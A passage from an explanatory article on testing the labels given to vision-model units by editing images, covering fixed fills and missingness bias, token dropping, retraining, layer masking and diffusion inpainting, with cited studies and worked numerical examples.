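# Adding and removing concepts in images to test what a vision model's units respond to

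## Why test a unit by editing images

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and computes something about it, such as which of several hundred kinds of scene the image shows. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, each of which outputs a large set of numbers. Some of those numbers appear to track things that people have words for. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained to sort photographs into 365 scene categories. They found one output that rises when an aeroplane is in view, although the training data contained no label for aeroplanes.

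Researchers record such findings by giving each part of the network a short label for what it responds to, such as "aeroplanes" or "steam trains". They mostly choose the labels by looking at the images that activate the part most strongly, and those images can mislead. Editing an image is a more direct check. Researchers can remove the steam train from a photograph, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the response falls.

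### Units, activations and hypotheses

A unit is a part of the model that outputs a single number for each image. That number is the unit's activation, a(x) for an image x. In the simplest case, the unit is a single neuron. In convolutional networks, which most of the early work examined, a convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of values, one for each position, called a channel or, in older papers, a feature map. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses "unit" for a channel averaged over all its positions, which gives one number per image. A unit can also be a learned feature direction, which is a weighted sum of many neurons' outputs, with weights found by a separate algorithm.

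Most convolutional layers then pass their values through a rectified linear function, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero (relu(x) = max(x, 0)). The measured effect of an edit can depend on whether one reads the unit before or after this step. Suppose a channel has four positions, with the values −3, −1, 8 and −2 before the ReLU. Their average is 0.5. After the ReLU the values are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the average is 2. An edit that lowers the second position from −1 to −5 before the ReLU changes the first average to −0.5 but leaves the second at 2. Averaging also means that an object that excites one position strongly may move the average no more than a faint response spread over the whole grid.

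A unit hypothesis is a claim, usually in words, about which visual concept makes a unit respond. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed paid workers the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, cropped to the active region, and asked what they had in common. Bau and colleagues automated this step. They marked the positions where a unit's activation was in its top 1%, compared them with the output of a segmentation model for 1,825 concepts, and labelled the unit with the concept that had the best overlap (the area in both regions divided by the area in either). The best match can still be loose, as with the aeroplane unit, where the overlap was 9.0%.

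*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that uses generated pictures. A language model proposed a concept, an image generator drew five pictures of it, and the concept was scored by the unit's mean activation on them. After ten rounds and a final summarising step, the highest-scoring concept became the unit's label. One unit in a scene-classifying network was labelled "steam train".

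### What the top images leave open

Suppose the strongest images for this unit all show a locomotive on rails under a plume of smoke. The labels "steam train", "rails" and "smoke" all fit, as would a mixture such as "dark metal with smoke above it". Another hundred photographs of steam trains will not help much in choosing between these labels, because nearly all such photographs contain the same three things. Smoke and rails are co-occurring cues, which are things that tend to appear with the concept and could drive the unit in its place.

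Telling trains from tracks is a known problem in computer vision. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, studied models that learn to locate objects from image-level labels alone, and found that they tend to fail when an object consistently appears with the same background. They grouped the network's internal responses for each of 1,000 object classes and had a person mark the groups that responded to something other than the object. In 182 classes, the person marked at least one group. Discarding the marked groups raised localisation accuracy from 42% to 80% for speedboats and from 32% to 60% for snowmobiles. Kolesnikov and Lampert did not test labels of single units, but the photographs are ambiguous in the same way.

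*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a feature map whose top image patches seem to have little in common. Projecting the map's activity back to the pixels suggested that it responds to the grass behind the objects. Someone who looked only at the foreground would have mislabeled the map or given up on labeling it.

The position of a unit's response only partly shows whether it detects trains or rails, because each position in a deep layer draws on a sizeable patch of the image. Zhou and colleagues estimated that this patch was about 72 pixels across for the last convolutional stage of their scene network, which can be enough to include both wheels and rails. A unit that is active over the locomotive could therefore still be a rail detector. Using generated images doesn't solve the problem, since an image generator asked for a realistic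 photo of a steam train will very likely draw the rails as well.

Another option is to compute an image from scratch instead of using photographs, adjusting its pixels until the unit's activation is as high as possible. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued that this separates what causes a response from what merely correlates with the causes. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this claim with human participants. Each participant saw nine reference images for a unit, either photographs or computed images, and then two copies of another photograph that strongly activated the unit. A plain square patch covered part of each copy. In one copy, the patch was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. The participant had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

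Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants who saw no reference images reached 60%, presumably by assuming that prominent objects matter. Those who saw reference photographs or computed images reached 66% to 68%. The two patch positions were the most different ones available in each photograph, which made the question easier, but people who saw the unit's top images still got about a third of the answers wrong.

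Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, conclude that labels generated without further experiments are often unreliable descriptions of what causes a model's behaviour. Similarly, in neuroscience, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, report that over 70% of the brain localisations they inferred from strong activation alone failed a check with edited images.

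### The steps of the test

Editing images can separate concepts that usually appear together. If photographs almost never show a steam train without rails, for example, one can remove the rails from a photograph of a train.

1. Choose source images, the images as they are before any edit. To take a concept out, one needs images that contain it and excite the unit. To put a concept in, one needs images that lack it and leave the activation room to rise.
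2. Edit the hypothesized concept in each source image and keep the rest the same, as far as the tool allows.
3. Run the source image and the edited image through the same unchanged model and read the unit both times.
4. Compare the two activations, over enough images that one odd picture does not decide the result.

A removal edit takes the hypothesized concept out. An insertion edit puts it in, as when Rott Shaham and colleagues' system added antelope horns to a picture of a horse to see how a neuron would react. A replacement edit exchanges the concept for something else; one of the edits that Golbari and colleagues describe swaps a human face for an animal's. The quantity of interest is the activation change:

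activation change = a(edited image) − a(source image)

A drop is therefore a negative number. For an invented example, take two units that both output 6.0 on the same photograph of a steam train on rails. Both have top images full of steam trains, and both have received the label "steam train". On a picture of an empty meadow they output 0.2 and 0.3. The edits then give these results:

| Edit | Unit A: activation after the edit | Unit A: change | Unit B: activation after the edit | Unit B: change |
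|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the train, keep rails and smoke | 0.9 | −5.1 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Remove the rails, keep train and smoke | 5.7 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −5.2 |
| Replace the steam train with an electric one | 2.3 | −3.7 | 5.9 | −0.1 |
| Insert a steam train into the meadow, without rails | 5.1 | +4.9 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

Unit A behaves as its label predicts. Unit B looks like a rail detector that got its label because trains run on rails. Replacing the steam train with an electric train tests the label's wording, which removing the train cannot do, because a unit that responded to trains in general would have stayed near 6.0 after the replacement. The table doesn't rule out that smoke contributes to Unit A's response, and testing that would require a separate edit.

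Real results are seldom this clear, and a unit's activation can fall or rise for reasons other than the concept in its label. Still, the real unit with this label passed a first check of this kind. Its activation fell to near zero after Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove the steam train.

### Switching off units and explaining predictions

Two other techniques look similar but are used to answer different questions. In the first, often called ablation, the researcher leaves the image unchanged and switches off the unit inside the network. Bau and colleagues did this by setting a unit's output to zero, without retraining the network. They chose the four units, out of 512 in a layer, that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, which were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching them off reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4%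 to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. With the 20 most important units off, it fell to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene types barely changed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports a compatible pattern for single units: switching one off rarely lowers overall accuracy much, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on some classes.

Ablation shows what the rest of the network does with a unit's output, but not what in the image produced that output. The ski resort figures would be the same if the "snow" unit actually responded to any bright slope. A unit can also have an accurate label and hardly matter for a given decision, since Bau and colleagues could switch off the 492 least important units in the layer and lose only 3.7 points on ski resorts. Editing an image changes the input that reaches the unit, so a full account of the unit needs both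 image edits and ablation.

The second technique is counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues proposed for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Such an explanation identifies the smallest change, altering as few values as possible, that would have led the model to return a different result. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a somewhat higher income would have led to approval. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) focuses on which minimal change to the input would change the prediction.

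A counterfactual explanation starts with a chosen outcome and searches for an edit that produces it. In a unit test, the researcher chooses the edit based on a hypothesis and then measures the response. Counterfactual explanations also target the model's prediction, which depends on many units and may flip while the unit in question hardly changes. The term "counterfactual" is used for both methods. Golbari and colleagues call their edited images "counterfactuals", but they choose each edit from the concept and predict the response afterwards, so their work is closer to a unit test. Some hybrid methods search for an edit but target a unit.

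### Occlusion maps and missing segments

Researchers edited images to learn what a response depends on before today's image generators existed. Zhou and colleagues point to Keiji Tanaka's work, reviewed in 1993, which used simplified images to find out what visual neurons in the temporal cortex respond to.

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a convolutional network trained to classify images locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the summed activity of one feature map in the fifth layer. They chose the feature map that responded most strongly to the intact image. Plotting either quantity against the position of the square gives an occlusion map. In a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both the probability of the correct class and the activity of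 the feature map.

The other two pictures Zeiler and Fergus show are more instructive. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the text on the bodywork, while the classifier depended most on the wheel. In a picture with people and a dog, the map responded to the faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. The three pictures are only examples, but they show that what drives a unit and what drives the prediction can be different parts of the same image. They also used the drops in activity to check their visualizations of what the feature maps respond to, which makes this an early case of editing an image to test an interpretation of a unit.

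Zhou and colleagues removed whole objects instead of squares. They took scene photographs in which people had outlined and named every object, and removed one segment at a time, each time choosing the one that lowered the correct class score least, until the network misclassified the scene. The last correctly classified image contained roughly the minimum the network needed. For bedrooms, this image still contained the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. For bookstores, it contained a bookcase in 96%. These edits remove a nameable thing, as testing a hypothesis about a unit requires, but Zhou and colleagues measured their effect on the scene class and not on single units.

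To test units, they returned to small patches, moving an 11-by-11-pixel patch of random values across each of a unit's top images in steps of three pixels. This made about 5,000 copies of every image. Mapping the change in activation at each patch position showed which spots the unit depended on, and averaging these maps over the top images gave the 72-pixel estimate above. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) classes both the grey square and the random patch as "input modification" methods.

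Both kinds of patch remove a region of the image rather than a single concept. A patch over the lower half of a locomotive hides wheels, rails and gravel at once, so the map shows where the unit is sensitive but not which of these it responds to. The patch also adds edges and a texture that the photograph did not have, and these may cause part of the change in activation, an effect researchers call missingness bias.

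## Erasing a region with a fixed fill

The simplest removal edit erases the part of the image that shows the concept. Deleting a word from a sentence still leaves a sequence of words, but a convolutional network slides its filters over every position in a complete grid of numbers, so the erased region has to be filled with other numbers. The network processes these like any other part of the image.

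A fixed fill replaces the erased region with a colour, blur or noise that is not matched to the scene. It needs no second model and takes almost no compute, even for thousands of images. But the fill itself can cause part of the change in activation, as the patches in an occlusion map can, and a single measurement cannot separate that part from the effect of removing the concept.

### What each fill adds to the image

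| Fill | What it adds | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A flat dark patch, with sharp edges wherever the surroundings are lighter | The outline of the region, and the colour of any object that was already black |
| Mean colour of the dataset | A flat greyish patch, with edges against both bright and dark surroundings | The outline, and the colour of grey objects |
| One random colour per image | A flat patch whose contrast with the scene varies from image to image | The outline |
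| Noise (a random colour for each pixel) | A dense, fine texture that photographs rarely contain | The outline |
| Blur | A smooth patch, usually with weak edges | Coarse colours and shapes |

Even a very simple filter responds to the new edges. Consider an invented filter that detects vertical edges by subtracting each pixel's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbour. On a row of six bright sky pixels, all 0.8, it outputs 0 everywhere. Blacking out the middle two pixels changes the row to 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and the outputs to 0, −0.8, 0, 0.8, 0. After the ReLU, one position outputs 0.8, although the erased sky contained nothing that the filter detects. A grey fill of 0.45 would reduce this to 0.35. On a night sky of 0.1, the grey fill still produces 0.35, but the black fill produces only 0.1, so the colour that disturbs the filter less depends on the photograph.

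Blur avoids most of this but removes less information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, heavily blurred whole photographs and could still roughly tell by eye what they showed. A unit that responds to coarse shape or colour could keep much of its activation under a blur, and a researcher might wrongly take this as evidence against its label.

### Why black is not neutral

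Black is a popular fill because its pixel value is zero, which contributes nothing in a model that only multiplies inputs by weights and adds them up. Jain and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails if the model also adds constants, as neural networks usually do, or if only part of the image is black. Many image models also subtract the dataset's mean colour from each pixel before the first layer, so the colour that enters as zero is a dull grey.

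The problem is easy to see in integrated gradients, a method that scores each pixel by its contribution to a model's output. The method compares the image x with a baseline image x′, which is meant to represent the absence of content. It blends gradually from x′ to x and tracks how steeply the output f changes with each pixel along the way:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope of f with respect to pixel i between x′ and x)

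The scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′) for any baseline, but a pixel that already has the baseline's value scores zero because the first factor is zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that a black baseline therefore gives the black parts of a killer whale no importance, however much the classifier depends on them. A baseline of any other single colour does the same to objects of that colour. They compare this to a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar of zero is fatal, so zero is a poor way to represent a missing measurement, even though it may seem a natural choice.

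Sturmfels and colleagues then considered several alternatives. An image as far as possible from the original in every pixel avoids the blindness, but it carries a lot of information about the original, so it represents absence poorly. A blurred baseline favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Random noise treats neighbouring pixels as independent, which they are not in photographs. Averaging over many real training images accounts for how pixels vary together, but takes more computation. They compared these baselines by replacing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how fast the classifier's output fell, but did not name a best one. The blurred baseline did especially well when they also used blur for the replacement, so the comparison itself depended on the choice of fill.

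Erasing an object with a fixed fill can similarly fail to show that a unit responds to it. Steam locomotives are mostly black, so blacking one out removes the wheels, rivets and highlights but leaves a black shape with the outline of a locomotive. If the unit responds to that silhouette, its activation will barely change.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this kind of leak in a classifier. In images that the classifier had labelled correctly, they covered the main object with a mask that matched its outline exactly. For comparison, they cut the mask into four pieces and swapped them between opposite corners, which kept the masked area but destroyed the outline. With black or grey masks, the classifier lost much less accuracy on classes such as sunglasses and obelisk when the mask was intact than when it was rearranged,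 which suggests that it recognised them by their silhouettes. The mask's colour also helped, because sunglasses are often black and obelisks often grey. In other classes, the colour misled the classifier. For example, it often labelled prairie grouse as black grouse under black masks.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues named missingness bias and measured it in detail. They compared two classifiers of similar size on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set. They divided each of 10,000 test images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. A patch's salience is how strongly a standard ResNet-50's output depends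 on its pixels, which is a rough measure of relevance. They blacked out the removed patches for ResNet-50 and left them out of the set for ViT-S.

With half the patches blacked out at random, ResNet-50 disproportionately predicted a few unrelated classes such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph covered in scattered black squares somewhat resembles. ViT-S still predicted the classes about equally often, as it should on a balanced set of images. ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of important content can't be the main explanation. Once a quarter of the image was removed, its new predictions were far from the original ones in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. When ViT-S changed its prediction, it tended to switch to a related class, such as from flatworm to sea slug.

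Filling with the mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel gave much the same result as black, while blurring weakened the bias but did not remove it. The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks and when the erased regions were irregular instead of square. It was weaker for very large patches.

Comparing ResNet-50 with ViT-S changes both the architecture and the erasing method, so Jain and colleagues also blacked out pixels for ViT-S. This biased ViT-S much less than ResNet-50, though more than leaving the patches out did, so a good part of the difference comes from the architecture. But black patches can still mislead a transformer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover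 irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible.

Sridhar and colleagues express the bias as one number. Let P_clean(c) be the share of intact images that the model assigns to class c, and P_erased(c) the share after random erasure. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

bias = Σ P_erased(c) × log(P_erased(c) / P_clean(c)), summed over all classes c

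Suppose a model labels half of all intact scans "healthy" and half "tumour", and erasure shifts this to 80% and 20%. The bias is then 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. If the proportions stay the same, the bias is zero. The measure therefore misses errors that cancel out. If erasure changed the labels of ten scans from "healthy" to "tumour" and ten others from "tumour" to "healthy", the bias would still be zero.

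Tests of a unit hypothesis usually erase one object rather than dozens of squares scattered over the picture. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the pattern made a large difference. They averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over all amounts of blacking out, from none to the whole image, and got 0.181 when 16-by-16 patches went in random order but 0.340 when the most salient patches went first. Erasing the most useful content first did less damage because those patches lie close together and form one blob.

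In another experiment, closer to a test of individual units, Jain and colleagues took 21,634 photographs containing people and blacked out the people where no other labelled object overlapped them. They then checked whether a ResNet-50 trained to list all the objects in a scene still listed the same other objects. Its lists changed more than those of a ViT-S that was given the photographs without the patches covering the people. Some of the change may be justified, since a person standing on water is real evidence for a surfboard, but the result suggests that erasing a whole object can also disturb a convolutional network's response to the other objects in the scene.

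### Explanations that change with the colour

Jain and colleagues also examined how the bias affects LIME, a widely used method for explaining individual predictions. LIME covers random sets of patches with a colour, in this case 1,000 times per image, and records the model's score for the class it originally predicted. It then fits a linear model that predicts this score from which patches were left uncovered, and uses each patch's weight as its importance. The choice of colour can therefore affect the result.

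One experiment used LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. The sets of patches LIME rated most important were compared for each of the 28 pairs of colours. They agreed hardly more than randomly chosen sets would. With ViT-S, agreement was necessarily perfect, because the patches were omitted rather than filled with a colour.

A second experiment, a top-k ablation test, removed the k patches that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the prediction changed. A good explanation should change the prediction after fewer removals than a bad one. For each model, the experiment compared the model's own LIME explanations with those of a copy trained from a different random start, those of the other architecture, and random rankings. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the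 model's own explanations worked best, followed by its copy's, while the other architecture's explanations and the random rankings had little effect.

The ResNet-50 result shows that testing units by erasing parts of an image can mislead. Editing the right patches had nearly the same effect as editing arbitrary ones, because the black squares themselves caused most of the effect. A researcher who looked only at the right patches would have seen a large effect and taken it as confirmation.

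### Dropping tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer makes it possible to leave a region out instead of covering it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the image into patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position.
2. Discard the tokens of the patches to be erased.
3. Pass the remaining tokens, with their original positions, through the model's attention layers, which combine information across tokens and accept sets of any size.
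4. Read the prediction, or the unit, as usual.

Without a fill, there is no colour to choose and no artificial edge. The model's weights also stay the same, which matters when testing its units. Jain and colleagues found that retraining ViT-S on images with missing patches hardly changed its behaviour, so the original model can already handle them.

The method is coarse because it can only remove whole patches. When an object's border runs through a patch, Jain and colleagues discard the entire patch, including some of the surroundings. For thin things such as rails, this could also remove much of the gravel and the lower wheels. The positions of the remaining tokens still show where the gap is, so in principle the outline isn't completely hidden. If a unit's value is an average over positions, it now covers fewer of them, so removing patches where the unit was inactive would raise the average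 even if nothing else changed.

The larger limit is that token dropping does not carry over to convolutional networks, since their filters need a value at every position.

### Retraining on erased images

Another approach is to train the network on images with erased regions. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out at random. The retrained network's predictions changed far less when patches were removed, and its LIME explanations now clearly beat random ones in the top-k test.

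*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", a test of methods that rank pixels by importance. ROAR replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour, trains a new network from scratch on these images, and measures its accuracy. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting to average out chance differences between networks.

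In their test of removing pixels at random, ResNet-50 reached 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet images but only 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced. Networks trained on such altered images reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently still held most of the information needed to tell the classes apart, but the original network could not use it. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply even when most of the useful information remains.

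Retraining has a fundamental drawback for testing units because it produces a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this of their own test, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still informative about a ranking. That argument doesn't help with a unit, because a network trained from a new random start has no counterpart to, say, channel 150 in the original. Even if training continues from the existing weights, the channel may come to respond to something else. The retrained network can also learn to use cues that the original ignored. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of two features that nearly always occur together, when the original model uses only the first. If the first is removed and the model is retrained, the new model can rely on the second, so the removal appears harmless.

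ROAR scores can also mislead because they depend on the shape of the erased region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random removal on a dataset of bird photographs, one erasing scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. With half the image erased, the retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. Neither removal reflects anything about the original model, but the rectangle would get a much better score.

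They then blurred the importance maps from existing methods before choosing which pixels to remove. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, yet one type of smoothing improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to smooth maps producing more compact regions. Two erasures of equal area can therefore remove very different amounts of content, so a control erasure should match the original in shape as well as size.

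### Masking inside convolutional layers

Balasubramanian and Feizi looked for a way to give convolutional networks something like token dropping without retraining. Their method, layer masking, carries a map of the erased region through the network and applies it again at each layer:

1. Set the erased positions to zero, then fill a narrow band just inside the border with the average of the neighbouring values that remain. Continue inward until the band is at least as wide as the layer's filter.
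2. Apply the layer as usual.
3. Update the map. A position in the output counts as present if at least one present input contributed to it.
4. Repeat for the next layer. When the network finally averages over all positions, divide by the share that is present, so that the hole does not pull the average down.

The band in the first step prevents artificial edges. Without it, filters near the border combine real values with zeros. Balasubramanian and Feizi show the effect in a photograph of a dog with a square cut out of the middle. After the first block of layers in ResNet-50, unusually high activations form a bright line along the top edge of the square. The researchers suggest that the abrupt change triggers edge-sensitive filters, as in the invented sky example above. The line disappears when the band is used.

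When 16-by-16 patches were removed in random order, average accuracy over all amounts of erasure was 0.181 with black fill, 0.240 with grey fill and 0.577 with layer masking. With layer masking, the classifier also relied less on the outline of the mask, and LIME explanations overlapped more with the objects in the images.

Layer masking leaves the weights unchanged, so the units are still those of the original network, but it changes how their activations are computed, and each type of layer needs its own masked version. The values in the band are also invented, though they are less disruptive than zeros. Transformers were still more robust to erasure in these experiments.

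Anyone who uses the method to read a unit must also decide how to average its activations. Suppose a channel has 49 positions, all with activation 2, and 10 of them fall inside the hole. A plain average over all 49 drops from 2 to 1.59, although the channel's response outside the hole has not changed. Dividing that average by the share of positions still present, as in the fourth step, brings it back to 2.

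Some networks are trained on images with grey patches pasted in at random, which is a common technique. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way was much less sensitive to grey fills, but it still used the outline of the mask for classes such as sunglasses. Knowing how a network was trained therefore helps in choosing a fill.

### Correcting the output afterwards

Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's predictions without changing the network or the black patches. Their method, MCal, replaces the model's list of class scores z for an erased image with Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for an erased image matches the model's prediction for the intact one. Because the bias grows with the amount erased, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each amount.

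This consistently reduced the bias on medical images, texts and tables, and often did better than retraining or changing the architecture. For comparison, they also tried filling with the mean colour, which gave inconsistent results. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the model's output and not a deep flaw in how it represents images, though they allow that some types of model may be harder to correct.

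MCal does not help test a unit, because it applies its correction after the last layer and leaves every activation inside the network as it was with the black patches. Its success also does not show that the patches left the units undisturbed. The patches may shift many units and still change the class scores regularly enough for a simple formula to correct them.

### What this means for a single unit

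These studies mostly measured predicted classes, so conclusions about individual units are largely inferences. A classifier computes its prediction from the activations in its last layers, so if blacking out an unimportant patch changes the prediction, some of those activations must have changed too. The published results do not show which units changed or by how much.

Edge detectors are the most likely to become more active, given the bright line along the cut-out square in ResNet-50. In deeper layers, units that respond to grids, windows or black-and-white patterns should also become more active, especially when the erasure leaves several separate patches. A researcher who blacks out a dog and sees a unit become more active could easily conclude that dogs suppress the unit, when it actually responds to dark rectangles.

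Any unit's output can also fall for reasons unrelated to its label. Units in deep layers add up signals from earlier layers, some with negative weights. Suppose a "wheel" unit computes twice a wheel signal minus an edge signal. In a photograph with a wheel signal of 3 and an edge signal of 1, it outputs 5. Blacking out a cloud leaves the wheel signal at 3 but creates new edges that raise the edge signal to 4, so the output falls to 2. If a researcher were testing the label "cloud" for this unit, the drop would seem to confirm it.

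In a plain convolutional network, the effect of the fill can spread further in later layers. Each position in an early layer depends on only a small part of the image, so only positions near the fill can change. In the last layers, filling a patch in one corner can affect many positions.

Repeating the edit with different fills is an easy first check. If a unit's activation falls by 4.0 with black but only 0.6 with grey, the colour accounts for much of the first result. If it falls by about 4.0 with black, grey, noise and several bright colours, colour alone probably doesn't explain the drop. This still doesn't prove that the unit responds to the erased concept, because all of these fills have the same outline and destroy the same fine detail. Erasing an unrelated region of the same size and shape helps estimate how much of the drop comes from those two effects.

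Occlusion maps like those of Zeiler and Fergus partly control for the effect of the grey square itself, because the same square covers every part of the picture in turn. Comparing the drops in activation across positions is therefore more informative than the size of any one drop. However, the contrast between the square and its surroundings still varies across the image, and a grey square stands out more against snow than against a grey road.

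## Filling the erased region by inpainting

Inpainting replaces an erased region with generated content that fits its surroundings. If a dog is erased from a lawn, an inpainter fills the gap with more lawn, without the flat patch and hard edges of a fixed fill. This avoids much of the missingness bias, but the result also depends on a second neural network. Because that network is trained to fill holes plausibly, it may paint back the object the researcher wanted to remove when that object is the most plausible content.

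### From a mask to a finished image

A removal edit with a mask has four steps:

1. Find the object. A segmentation model outlines it and returns a mask M, a grid with a 1 for each pixel to replace and a 0 for each pixel to keep.
2. Widen the mask by a few pixels, which researchers call dilation, because outlines often miss some fur or a thin handle.
3. Generate new content from the visible pixels and the mask.
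4. Paste it into the source image: edited image = (1 − M) × source image + M × generated image.

The last step leaves every pixel outside the mask unchanged. The procedure can run without a person, which makes it practical for thousands of images. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) used automatic removal on all 80 object categories of COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, to measure how much classifiers depend on the other objects in a scene.

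### How a diffusion model fills the hole

Many current inpainters are diffusion models. In training, noise gradually covers a photograph until nothing else is left, and the network learns to undo this one small step at a time. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs the steps in reverse. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, turned an ordinary diffusion model into an inpainter without retraining it. To go from one noise level to the next lower one, their method does the following:

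1. Outside the mask, take the source image's own pixels and add fresh noise to match the lower level.
2. Inside the mask, take the current noisy image and have the network remove one step of noise.
3. Join the two parts along the mask.
4. Add noise to the whole picture to return to the higher level, then repeat the first three steps.

The visible content therefore stays fixed except for its noise, while the network repeatedly samples the content of the hole. The fourth step matters because the noisy pixels outside the mask are produced without regard to what the network has generated inside it. Without this step, the method filled a hole in a picture of a dog with fur that matched the dog's coat but made no sense at that spot. Going back and forth gives the network several attempts to fit both parts together, and the benefit levelled off at about ten repetitions.

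Other inpainters, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the image called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) demonstrates that joining two latents along a shrunken mask generally gives a different picture from joining the pixels, because the decoder is nonlinear. Compression also slightly alters pixels outside the mask, so the edited image differs from the original everywhere unless the researcher copies the original pixels back. *BrushNet* (2024) does this after decoding, using a blurred mask for a gradual transition, which makes the border slightly less accurate.

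### Averaging over several fills

A hole has many plausible fills, and a different starting noise produces a different one. A single edited image is therefore one sample, and the quantity to estimate is an average:

expected activation change = mean of a(x outside the mask, sampled fill) − a(x)

The method averages the unit's output over fills sampled from p(region | surroundings), the distribution of what could appear in the region given the visible pixels. Suppose a unit outputs 6.0 on the source image and 1.0, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.0 with four different fills. The mean over the fills is 1.5, so the estimated change is −4.5. Using only the first fill would have given −5.0, and using only the last would have given −3.0.

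Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, applied this idea to image classifiers before good inpainters existed. They slid a 10-by-10-pixel window across the image and, at each position, replaced its content with ten samples in turn. In one version, the samples came from the same position in other photographs, regardless of the surroundings. In the other, they came from a simple statistical model (a multivariate normal distribution) and were drawn to match the surrounding pixels in a 14-by-14 patch. The second version gave maps that were more concentrated on the object, while the first overrated parts of a saxophone that were easy to predict from the neighbouring pixels.

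They also applied the method to units inside the network, and found one feature map that responded mostly to animals' eyes and another that responded mostly to the background. Their "activation difference" is the original value minus the average, so it is positive when the activation drops. The method was slow, taking 20 to 70 minutes per image depending on the classifier.

### Generative fills against fixed fills

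*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) replaced the simple statistical model with a neural inpainter. Its method, FIDO, searches for the smallest set of original pixels that keeps a classifier's score high when the rest of the image is filled in. The paper compared mean colour, blur and noise with three fills computed from the surroundings: a local average, a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) and CA-GAN, a generator trained to produce realistic content.

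One test removed random pixels from 1,000 images, a change that should leave the object recognisable. The classifier gave the correct class a higher probability with the two neural fills than with any fixed fill. In another test, on 1,971 images, the maps made with CA-GAN had the smallest share of important pixels outside the box around the object.

The advantage did not hold on every measure. When Chang and colleagues used the maps to locate objects, those made with CA-GAN failed in 57.0% of images, those made with mean colour in 53.1% and those made with the local average in 46.7%. They argue that a map of the few pixels a classifier needs should not be expected to cover a box drawn around the whole object. That is reasonable, but it also makes this test weak evidence of which fill is best.

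In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) tested how well different ways of filling an erased region remove the object. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the holes in four ways, and checked how often a classifier still named the correct species or kind of bird.

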